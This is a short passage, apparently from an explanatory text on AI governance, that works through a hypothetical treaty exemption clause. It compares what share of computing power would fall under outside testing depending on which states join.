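With this clause, outside testing would cover 94 per cent of computing power if all ten states joined, assuming again that only the two large ones used the exemption, and only for a tenth of their computing power. The large state that refused the strict treaty might refuse this one too. If it did, but the three smaller newcomers still joined, coverage would be 67 per cent. If they also stayed out, coverage would be 52 per cent, slightly less than under the strict treaty. Before agreeing to the exemption, the negotiators would therefore need to find out whether it would bring in the second large state.
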